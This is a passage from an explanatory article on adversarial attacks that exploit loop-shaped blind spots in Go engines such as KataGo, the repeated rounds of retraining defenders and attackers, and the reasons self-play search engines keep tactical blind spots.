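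The network's activations also respond to the loop. Wang and colleagues made three pairs of positions in which changing or moving one or two stones closes or breaks a loop. The change doesn't affect the best moves or the safety of any group, and it shifts the score by at most one point. Even so, many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions in some pairs very differently. In layer 26 of a 40-block network, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared this network with a later one that had trained on loops.

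As a control, the researchers used a fourth pair in which the loop was already broken and the altered stone made no difference, and the channels showed nothing unusual. Their response was also weaker in the one pair where the looped group really was safe. These results show that the network detects large loops, but they don't show what it calculates from them. Wang and colleagues did not test whether these channels hold an inflated liberty count, and they did not overwrite the channels to see whether the error went away, as Du did with the ladder channel in Leela Zero. The channels may also just reflect an error made earlier in the network, since the networks trained on loops began to differ clearly from the others around layer 21.

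### Repairs and retrained attackers

In December 2022 KataGo began playing about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with loops. Wu had spent hours selecting them from the attacker's games and adding contrasting versions, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of loop.

This small change largely stopped the original attacker, which won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against a May 2023 KataGo network playing without search, and none of 400 when KataGo had 1,600 playouts.

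The researchers then trained the attacker further, against networks that had learned from the loop positions. It won 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 playouts, and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still used loops, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner. Its win rate against the undefended 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated this contest with later networks. They trained an attacker that won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 playouts. Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the attacker's win rate had fallen to 3%. Another attacker then won 75% of its games against the May network. It had started from the retrained attacker of 2023 and needed 293 more GPU-days of computation, while KataGo's own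 training had taken more than 41,000.

They also tried a more systematic defence, starting from the undefended 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The attacker played in 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than in the official run. The final network beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but lost to one trained against it afterwards.

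The table gives the win rates of attackers that had trained against the network in question.

| Network | KataGo at 4,096 playouts | KataGo with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

Each row has a different attacker, and the researchers stopped some of the training runs early, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean KataGo's defence got worse. The attack that won 75% in May 2024 also did better than its predecessor against the December network when KataGo had 65,536 playouts.

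The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against the nine-round network without showing them the intermediate versions. These attackers won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 playouts but only about 5% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. KataGo can therefore learn to resist any particular attack with fairly little computation, but what it learns carries over poorly to loops of another size or with a different group inside. A person who can beat one of these attacks can beat almost all of them the same way, by capturing the inner group in time.

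One attacker found a weakness that does not involve a loop. KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The attacker uses the delay to revive a dead group. The attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 playouts, although KataGo's input marks moves that are forbidden for repeating a position. More search helped much more against this attack than against loops.

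### Networks with transformer layers

If passing messages between neighbouring points causes the error, a transformer might avoid it. Wu was unsure whether it would. Ju and colleagues tested their two ten-block networks on 24 openings from the attacker's games that already contained a loop. They played each opening 30 times against the original attacker, 720 games in total. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the purely convolutional network and in 23.91% against the one with some transformer blocks.

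They also measured how well the networks predicted who would own the looped stones at the end, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed network. If this is an average over points, a network that always answered 0 would score 1, so the convolutional network was confidently wrong about the loops, and the mixed network did about as well on average as always answering 0.

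This is an improvement, but the attacker had not trained against either network. KataGo's repaired networks also did well against attackers they had already faced, and then lost to retrained ones.

Tseng and colleagues did retrain the attacker, against the nearly superhuman transformer engine mentioned earlier, which has 16 layers and had learned Go by self-play. The original attacker, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer had 512 playouts. After further training, it won 78% even when the transformer had 65,536 playouts. The transformer also misjudged a loop that the researchers set up on an 11×11 board, where no two points are far apart.

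So convolution is not necessary for the weakness, although Wu's message-passing account may still describe how convolutional networks develop it. Large loops are just as rare in a transformer's self-play training. The transformer tested was also weaker than current KataGo networks, and its training did not include the positions that Wu had selected. These experiments came before KataGo adopted transformers in the summer of 2026, so they don't show how well those networks would defend against a newly trained attacker.

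## Why stronger engines keep their blind spots

With convolution ruled out as the cause of the loop errors, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. They argue that an opponent with the same strength and the same reasoning may discourage exploration, and leave the network with a way of judging groups that fails badly on loops. Players and programmers have proposed other explanations for blind spots in general. The main ones combine into a single argument:

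1. In self-play both sides make the same error, so neither punishes it, and a pattern that both avoid disappears from the training games.
2. The search gives few playouts to moves with low priors, so it rarely finds a refutation that the policy underrates.
3. A network with a fixed number of layers learns rules of thumb where the position calls for an exact procedure.
4. Training rewards good results on average, so an error in rare positions costs the engine little.
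5. Therefore an engine can become much stronger and keep its blind spots.

Better training, deeper search or a better network might each remove a blind spot, but the premises give reasons why they may not. One or two of those reasons may be enough to explain why a particular blind spot persists.

### Two players with the same blindness

In January 2018, Leela Zero was about as strong as a 1-dan amateur and had just got into trouble with a ladder in an online game against a person. In Uberdude's forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck*, Bill Spight suggested "mutual blindness" as the reason. If neither side in self-play can tell whether a ladder works, neither plays it out, and the network gets no examples to learn from. Spight added that people who share a blindness have the same problem.

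moha had expected self-play to teach the network to avoid unclear ladders. But an opponent that can't read the ladder either can't exploit the error, so in self-play a ladder amounts to a gamble with a large effect on the result. The side that is behind has reason to take it. MikeKyle made a similar suggestion that July. If it is right, ladders don't disappear from the training games, and each one that runs to its end shows which side misjudged it.

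In the January thread, kwhyte predicted that a network would begin by treating all unclear ladders as working, because running in a ladder that works loses more than chasing in one that fails. It might also learn to continue a ladder before it learns not to start one, because stopping a third of the way across the board is disastrous. xela's three medium-sized networks fit the first prediction, and number 116, which kept following the ladder once it had started, fits the second. ELF and xela's smallest network seemed to err in the other direction. moha recalled that Leela Zero's preference had swung back and forth for a while, perhaps depending on whether a network had encountered more winning or losing ladders. Self-play may therefore preserve an error about ladders without determining its direction.

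One objection to this explanation is that the policy trains on the choices of the search, which reads further ahead than the network, so the search can still expose an error that both sides share. Leela Zero did eventually improve, and xela's 40-block network answered all four ladder questions correctly.

But self-play preserves an error that both sides share unless the training search reaches the refutation, and AlphaZero's 800 playouts are barely enough for a 42-move ladder even with high priors throughout. In MikeKyle's thread, chut described training without a deep enough search as the "blind leading the blind". KataGo's documentation describes a similar cycle. If the search consistently undervalues a tactic, all the recent games in the training data repeat the error, and the policy for the move can sink almost to zero. Noise at the root helps but does not always prevent this.

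Earlier Go engines were also known to misplay the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening pattern, and KataGo trained on hand-made positions to correct this. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked had no such positions in its training data. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it seems to have shown the same weakness in a game against the professional Ryan Li. That is only one game, but finding the weakness in a different kind of network suggests that the cause lies in the training.

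### A pass that lost the game

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues describe a case that combines a gap in self-play with a low prior. They trained their own version of AlphaZero to play Go, then trained a second program, the exploiter, solely to beat it. As in the later attack on KataGo, the exploiter's search drew the opponent's replies from the opponent's own policy. The AlphaZero engine was strong by older standards. Its policy network alone won every game against Pachi, a conventional program that used 100,000 playouts.

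The exploiter still learned to beat AlphaZero however many playouts AlphaZero used, though more playouts made the exploit take longer to find. The exploiter plays until the board is almost full, then both sides pass and the game ends. Human players would at that point remove the dead stones and award the game to AlphaZero. But the experiment's scoring rule, which is common in computer Go, left those stones on the board, so the exploiter won. AlphaZero's value output predicted a win for AlphaZero until the end.

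Timbers and colleagues' "best guess" is that AlphaZero learned to score such boards as losses at the very start of self-play, the only time it saw them, and had since forgotten this. As its play improved, its games would have stopped reaching these positions, leaving no training data to keep its value output accurate there.

The search failed to make up for this, in four steps:

1. The policy gave passing a very low prior, so the move didn't appear in the search tree until the very end of the game.
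2. When it did appear, the value output rated it at 1.0, on a scale where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win.
3. This high value attracted many playouts.
4. Further playouts corrected the value, in one instance to 0.23, but by then passing had so many playouts that AlphaZero chose it anyway.

The last step is the same slow correction that happens with perpetual checks. A move that gets many playouts while it looks good keeps its lead in playouts long after its value falls.

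The part about forgetting remains a guess. Timbers and colleagues saved a network every 500 training steps, so they could have tested whether the early ones evaluated these boards correctly, but they report no such test. The mistake also concerns a scoring rule rather than a forced sequence that people would read better, so it isn't a tactical blind spot in the sense used here. The example is still useful because the paper gives both the prior and the changing value, which most reports of ladders omit.

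In chess, the exploiter beat an AlphaZero engine trained for 50,000 steps but failed against engines trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think it failed because it never won a first game against them, and so had nothing to learn from, rather than because longer training had removed the engines' weaknesses.

### How long a low prior delays the right move

KataGo's documentation shows three positions that an older 40-block network misjudged, with the network's prior for the correct move in each. Given these priors and the PUCT assumptions from the first section, the table shows how many playouts must pass through each position before the correct move gets its first one. The number depends on how much worse the move looks than the best alternative.

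| Prior of the correct move | Looks 0.3 worse | Looks 0.1 worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 33,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.03% | 440,000 | 49,000 |
| 0.008% | 6.3 million | 690,000 |

Training tends to sharpen the policy further. According to the same documentation, PUCT usually gives the move with the highest prior a slightly larger share of the playouts than its prior, even if all the moves have the same value. The policy then trains on this share, which makes an underrated refutation still harder to find.

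With unlimited playouts the search would eventually find the refutation, because PUCT never excludes a move for good and the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing, but that would take far more playouts than is practical. ez4u's Leela Zero tried the escape from a ladder only three times in 1.3 million playouts, Lc0 missed the mate in Plaskett's puzzle after 60 million, and KataGo still chose losing moves in five loop positions after a billion. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a proof by Coquelin and Munos that in the worst case the convergence time of UCT, the ancestor of PUCT, grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. The paper also constructs a family of artificial games in which deeper UCT search leads to worse decisions.

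More search can also make a Go engine less accurate. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested an 18-block KataGo network on 22 endgame problems that White can win by half a point, with the winning moves identified by an exact solver. KataGo's policy alone found a winning move in 58% of them, and a search of 100 playouts raised this to 74%. When they doubled the budget ten times, to 102,400 playouts, the success rate rose at first and then declined. A 6-block network improved steadily over the same range but reached only about 60%.

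In one problem the only winning move is K1. After 25,600 playouts, the search put nearly all further playouts into F11, a losing move. F11 had started with a low prior, so a low prior cannot explain the failure to find K1. KataGo's estimate of White's chances stayed below 40% for every move, including K1, so the search had no reliable values to guide it. These problems test judgements of half a point, so they are weak evidence of how often KataGo misses a capture. But they show that extra playouts help only as far as KataGo correctly evaluates the positions at the end of the lines it searches.

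### Rules of thumb in place of procedures

A network performs the same number of steps for every position, but ladders vary in length and loops in size. A conventional program repeats a step as many times as the position requires. Du's study suggests that Leela Zero's network has approximations that work on common ladders, and Wu suspects that KataGo's networks count liberties by a method that fails on loops. Husna and Müller found similar errors in endgames with several long corridors, where the network often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. Their solver calculates the exact value of each area and compares the values.

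The studies of learned look-ahead count against this explanation. If Lc0's network represents moves several half-moves ahead, it has learned more than familiar shapes. In MikeKyle's thread, moha argued that a deep enough network could also learn something like the rule of six, though this was probably close to the most complicated method that ordinary training can find.

The look-ahead found in Lc0 fades after about seven half-moves, which leaves plenty of room for errors in longer lines. A fixed number of layers limits how many steps of a procedure a network can carry out, but networks often fail well before this limit, as xela's 20-block network did with the ladder. Training seems instead to settle on a rule of thumb because the rule is right in nearly every position the network sees.

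KataGo's training on loop positions supports this version. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, its developer reported that the policy and value outputs had changed dramatically within two months after the positions were added to self-play, and were still improving with each new network, so the old design could evidently learn much more about loops than it had.

### Errors too rare to cost rating points

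Wu estimated that fewer than 0.1% of self-play games contain a large loop that matters. If an engine lost every such game when it should have won half of them, its overall win rate would fall by 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of a rating point. A match of 10,000 games without draws has a margin of error about twenty times as large. Neither training nor an ordinary test match would give much sign of the problem.

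Developers face the same trade-off when they decide what to work on. In 2018 players in MikeKyle's thread discussed adding a ladder module to the engines, and Spight asked why anyone should bother while programs were improving so quickly without one. Tryss pointed out that the engine would have to run the module on every atari in the search, which might take more time than it saved. According to dfan, there was also a scientific reason to leave it out of Leela Zero and ELF, which were meant partly to confirm that DeepMind's results could be repeated.

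A rare error loses an engine few games as long as opponents don't steer for the positions where it occurs. The cyclic attack showed that an opponent who looks for such an error can exploit it, however rarely it comes up in ordinary play.

But self-play and most rating matches between engines include no such opponent, so the objection doesn't weaken the explanation of how the error survives. It does challenge the use of ratings as a measure of safety. Timbers and colleagues imagine two chess engines, one that loses only to a particularly clever line and one that always resigns. A perfect opponent beats both every time, although the first is far stronger. They propose measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a winning method, which would distinguish the two engines.

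### What each explanation predicts

The explanations disagree about which changes should help.

| Explanation | Larger network | More search during play | Added training positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors in self-play | Little help if the games stay the same | Helps if the search reaches the refutation | Large improvement |
| Low priors | Could make things worse if the policy becomes sharper | Helps, but at a steep cost | Help if they raise the right prior |
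| Rules of thumb | Pushes the failures out to longer or odder cases | Helps if exact results replace the estimates | Help mainly in similar positions |
| Rare errors cost little | Common patterns improve first | No clear prediction | Large improvement |

Larger networks are not consistently better at ladders. In xela's ladder test, the medium-sized networks did worse than two of the small ones, and only the largest network's policy took the ladder breaker into account. A sharper policy would explain why the medium-sized networks did worse, and greater capacity would explain why the largest did better, but the later networks had also trained for longer. Newer networks can also do worse than older ones. In the KataGo ladder of 2021, a newer 40-block network missed what an older one had found. Forgetting of the kind that Timbers and colleagues suspect would explain this, but so would chance,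 since there was only one position.

Networks can forget what they have learned. KataGo offers a network for the 9×9 board, trained for a few months on varied 9×9 positions, including many that the main networks had misjudged. It is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks on that board, but KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that it will have forgotten how to evaluate other sizes accurately. This change in the training data was far more drastic than the gradual loss of some patterns from self-play.

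More search has helped where the prior was the main obstacle, as with the knight sacrifice Sadler analysed. It has helped much less with loops, where the network misevaluates nearly every position along the way.

Adding positions to training is the best test of whether the blind spots come from a lack of examples. Jane Street reports that KataGo trained on the 120th problem of *Igo Hatsuyoron* without being told which moves people considered best, and found key moves it had missed before. Using loop positions in a few tenths of a percent of the training games was also enough for a large change. Both results fit that explanation. But retrained attackers showed that what KataGo learned about some loops carried over poorly to others. This fits a network that has learned a rule of thumb for each kind of loop it has met, and a shortage of examples alone wouldn't predict it.

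One result also suggests that self-play isn't necessary to produce the error. Ju and colleagues trained two ten-block networks on games between human amateurs, and the convolutional one still lost 70% of its games from the loop openings. Those networks were small, so they might have failed for other reasons. But large loops are presumably rare in amateur games too, and that rarity, combined with a rule of thumb, would explain the error without self-play.

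### Trap states in older tree searches

Tree search had trouble with tactics even before engines used neural networks. Ramanujan and colleagues proposed in 2010 that traps, positions in which the opponent has a short forced win, explain why the tree-search algorithm UCT worked so well in Go and so badly in chess. They examined 200 grandmaster games at several stages. After 47 half-moves, a player was at risk of stepping into a shallow trap in roughly 12% of the games. They considered such traps very unlikely in Go because the result depends on territory across the whole board rather than the capture of one piece.

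UCT barely distinguished a trap from a good move. In one position with a level-5 trap, it valued the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, although the losing move's true value was −1. Averaging over many replies hid the one that refuted the move. UCT has no policy, so a low prior could not have caused the error. Ladders and loops suggest that Go has a similar problem, since capturing a large enough group decides the game much as checkmate does.

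In December 2017, soon after AlphaZero's first chess results, the engine programmer Daniel Shawul wondered how it avoided these traps. One reply blamed UCT's tactical errors on its random play, which AlphaZero didn't use. Shawul answered in *Search traps in MCTS and chess* that his own engine didn't use random play either, but still needed a great many playouts to explore a line with a queen sacrifice. H. G. Muller saw the same weakness in any selective search, including alpha-beta programs that cut unpromising moves too aggressively. He thought the part that proposes moves should be less a strong player than "an inquisitive one".

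### Hybrids with minimax search

Shawul considered a larger exploration constant, which would make the search try more moves at each position. That helps with traps but leaves too many lines to follow. Replacing the average with a minimax value, so that each position takes the value of its best move, seemed to work better. The scores became more stable and the engine solved more tactics, though the only example in the thread is one win over a simple program.

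Other researchers kept the averages and added short minimax searches that examine every move to a fixed depth. In *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, Baier and Winands argue that a highly selective tree is more likely to miss individual moves. In later work with evaluation functions, they tried minimax during the simulated games, in place of those games, and to set the priors of moves. *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations (Extended Abstract)* reports that setting priors gave the strongest hybrid. This method addresses the low-prior problem directly, because finding a refutation a few moves deep raises the prior of the right move before the main search begins. However, these short searches won't reach the end of a 42-move ladder.

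In a bachelor's thesis, Sadybakasov combined Stockfish's search with MCTS-Solver, which passes proven wins and losses up the tree instead of averages. Sadybakasov reported that the combination solved the problem of finding traps in chess.

A hybrid search can improve play without helping with traps. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) presents a search that combines averages with minimax values. Traps motivated the work, but the researchers could not construct a position in the board game Breakthrough where the method helped with one. Better simulated games or MCTS-Solver already handled them. The method still improved play. The researchers attribute this to short-term tactical information that the simulated games miss. *Hybrid Minimax-MCTS and Difficulty Adjustment for General Game Playing* (2023) reports that another hybrid beat UCT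 at Reversi but did worse at the smaller games Tapatan and Alquerque. Neither paper shows how a hybrid would perform with a network as strong as KataGo's.

### Exploration and correction in KataGo

During training, KataGo adds noise to its move priors so that the search explores moves it would otherwise neglect. The usual noise amounts to picking about ten moves at random and giving each an extra prior of around 2.5%. On an empty board with 361 legal moves, any given move gets this boost in only about 3% of searches. In KataGo's three examples, however, the correct move still had a higher prior than almost any move picked at random. KataGo therefore concentrates half of the noise on moves whose priors stand out in this way. Its developers have not tested the change in a controlled run.

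KataGo also flattens the policy slightly at the root. For most of the game, it raises each prior to the power 1/1.1 and rescales the results, which roughly doubles a prior of 0.01%. If the search finds a move as good as the others, the move's prior then tends to recover instead of fading. When the search finds a surprising move, KataGo records that position more often in the training data, so the discovery has more influence on the next network.

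Other changes act during play. KataGo has a second policy output, the "optimistic policy", trained mainly on positions where the player to move soon did much better than the network had expected. This policy is more likely to propose a line that works only because of a hidden tactic, and it adds 40 to 90 rating points. As of June 2023, KataGo did not use it in self-play because nobody knew what would happen if this bias fed back into training.

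When a deeper search shows that the network misjudged a local sequence, KataGo also applies part of the correction elsewhere in the search tree, wherever the same last two moves occur with the same stones around them. This adds another 30 to 60 rating points and reduces the need to discover the same error in every variation. The search must still follow the sequence far enough in one branch to expose the error.

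In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) found many positions in which AlphaZero's policy and value outputs contradict each other. They reduced this misalignment by up to 76% by changing the training method. In the dissertation *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) describes such failures as "disguised by search". Making the two outputs agree helps only if at least one of them is right. In the Timbers case, the policy discouraged passing but the value output was badly wrong, so trusting the value more would have made matters worse.

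KataGo's documentation reports most of these gains in rating points, without counting blind spots before and after, so the gains could come entirely from common positions. Its opening books provide more direct evidence of corrected errors. An algorithm makes these books by building and continually extending a large tree of analysed positions. According to KataGo's notes on one variation, live analysis showed "value blindness", which the algorithm found and corrected along with several other errors. An engine can look up these corrections only while the game stays within the book.
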